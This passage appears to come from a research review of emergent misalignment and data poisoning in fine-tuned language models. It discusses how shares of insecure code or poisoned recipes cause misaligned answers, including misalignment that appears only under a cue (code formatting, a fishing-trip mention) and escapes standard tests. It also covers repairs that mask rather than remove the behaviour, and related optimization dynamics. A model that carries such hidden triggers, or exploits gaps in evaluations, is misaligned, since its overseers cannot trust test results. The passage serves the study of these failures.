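These numbers don't establish a single threshold. The figures from Ouyang and colleagues are the least reliable, because their abstract, results and conclusion disagree about the effect of 10–25% wrong data. The studies also measure different things, and dishonesty is easier to produce than malice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. They compared eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found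 that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and which ones do depends on the model. Two datasets with 25% bad answers could therefore have quite different effects, which is another reason the share is a crude measure.

A model can also change internally before its answers change. Wang and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad answers. Strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature was already more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

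### Misalignment that depends on a cue

The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a standard test can miss the change because its prompts lack cues from the training data. They asked their models the usual questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code, as in the insecure examples. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the prompts with this instruction, and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

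Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate under the cue only to 25.0%. This looks more like the result with planted documents than with synthetic labels. Once the training data contained enough bad examples to teach the behaviour, the ordinary chat did little to reduce it.

A second experiment used only recipes, so the harmful and harmless data had the same form. The fish recipes contained poison and the others were harmless. When 20% of the training recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model scored as well as the original on a truthfulness test that didn't mention fish or the sea, so most of its behaviour seems to have been intact.

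This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found misalignment on ordinary questions at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the prompt didn't indicate which kind would follow, and their data contained no ordinary conversation. Dubiński and colleagues used chat data that resembled the test questions and taught the model to answer them well. The two groups also graded the answers differently. Chat data don't always have such a large effect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat to bad advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and the type of bad advice mattered more.

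The same problem affects attempts to repair a model. A low misalignment score after a short repair is poor evidence that the misalignment has gone. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 10,000 helpful chat answers and could still bring out the bad behaviour with a coding cue. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappears after controlling for differences in answer length.

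### Small groups with opposing signals

Early in training, a network may be unable to tell two kinds of example apart. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) studied small groups of examples that share a strong feature but need different outputs. In CIFAR-10, for example, a bright blue sky usually means a plane, but it also appears behind birds and other objects. Until the network learns finer features, strengthening the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on planes and raises it on other objects in front of a sky.

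They found these groups by recording the loss on every training image and picking out those whose loss changed most in a single step. As training went on, the losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions by growing amounts, until the loss on the whole dataset spiked.

A single weight w shows how such swings can grow. Near its best value, which we can take as zero, the loss is about ½hw², where h is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, w changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

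In the simplified model that Rosenfeld and Risteski analyse, the starting curvature is roughly proportional to the share of unusual examples multiplied by the squared size of their feature. This product is 10 if 0.1% of the examples have a feature of size 100, and also if 10% have a feature of size 10. A rare group can therefore have a large influence if its feature is large enough, as the distant point did when it reduced a small network's margin.

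They prove that the curvature first falls, as the network learns to ignore the feature, and then rises again. It rises because the network amplifies the signals it needs, which also makes its output more sensitive to small changes in how it uses the opposing feature. They don't prove that the growing swings follow, but they observe them in simulations and in several image networks.

They saw the same behaviour in a transformer trained on text. In one pair of groups, a colon was followed by the word "the" in one group and by a new line in the other. Their evidence comes mostly from images, though, and they identified the groups partly by eye.

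These outliers affect how the whole network trains, but not necessarily for the worse. When Rosenfeld and Risteski used steps so small that training resembled gradient flow, the opposing features kept growing stronger. With ordinary steps, the features slowly weakened as the losses swung back and forth. The instability may therefore help the network stop relying on a crude feature such as the colour of the sky.

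### Whether a better solution was available

A network of the same size trained on unique text predicted new text better than the network trained on repeated text, so the latter could have represented a better solution than the one it found. After fine-tuning, models first trained on repeated data still did worse than models first trained on unique data, and even did worse than models trained from scratch.

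But the better solution may not have had a lower training loss. Suppose the loss is 2.5 per token, and the network then memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, which lowers the average loss by 0.25. The loss on all the other text could then rise by almost 0.28 before the average returned to 2.5. In this illustrative case, gradient descent could reduce the training loss while making the model worse at predicting new text.

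With synthetic labels, the model can also represent the correct rule w, but w + p·δ fits the mixed data better. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate the exact minimum of the training loss, so a better optimizer wouldn't help. Like the poisoned models, the model has learned a pattern that was in its training data. A poisoned model that ignored the trigger would have been safer but would have predicted the planted documents less well. In the state space models, by contrast, the special sequence was correctly labelled and the good student fitted it.

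Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, although the training data contained no such answers. A dataset of coding tasks doesn't determine how a model should reply to someone who is bored, so many different models could fit it. Implicit bias determines which of them training reaches. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes that misalignment emerges when adopting a bad persona is the best way to lower the fine-tuning loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support, since misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. Changing the learning schedule didn't lead to a meaningfully different solution.

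However, there is good evidence that gradient descent could have found better solutions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. In many of these runs, then, gradient descent passed through a better model before it reached the misaligned one. For models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's service, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.
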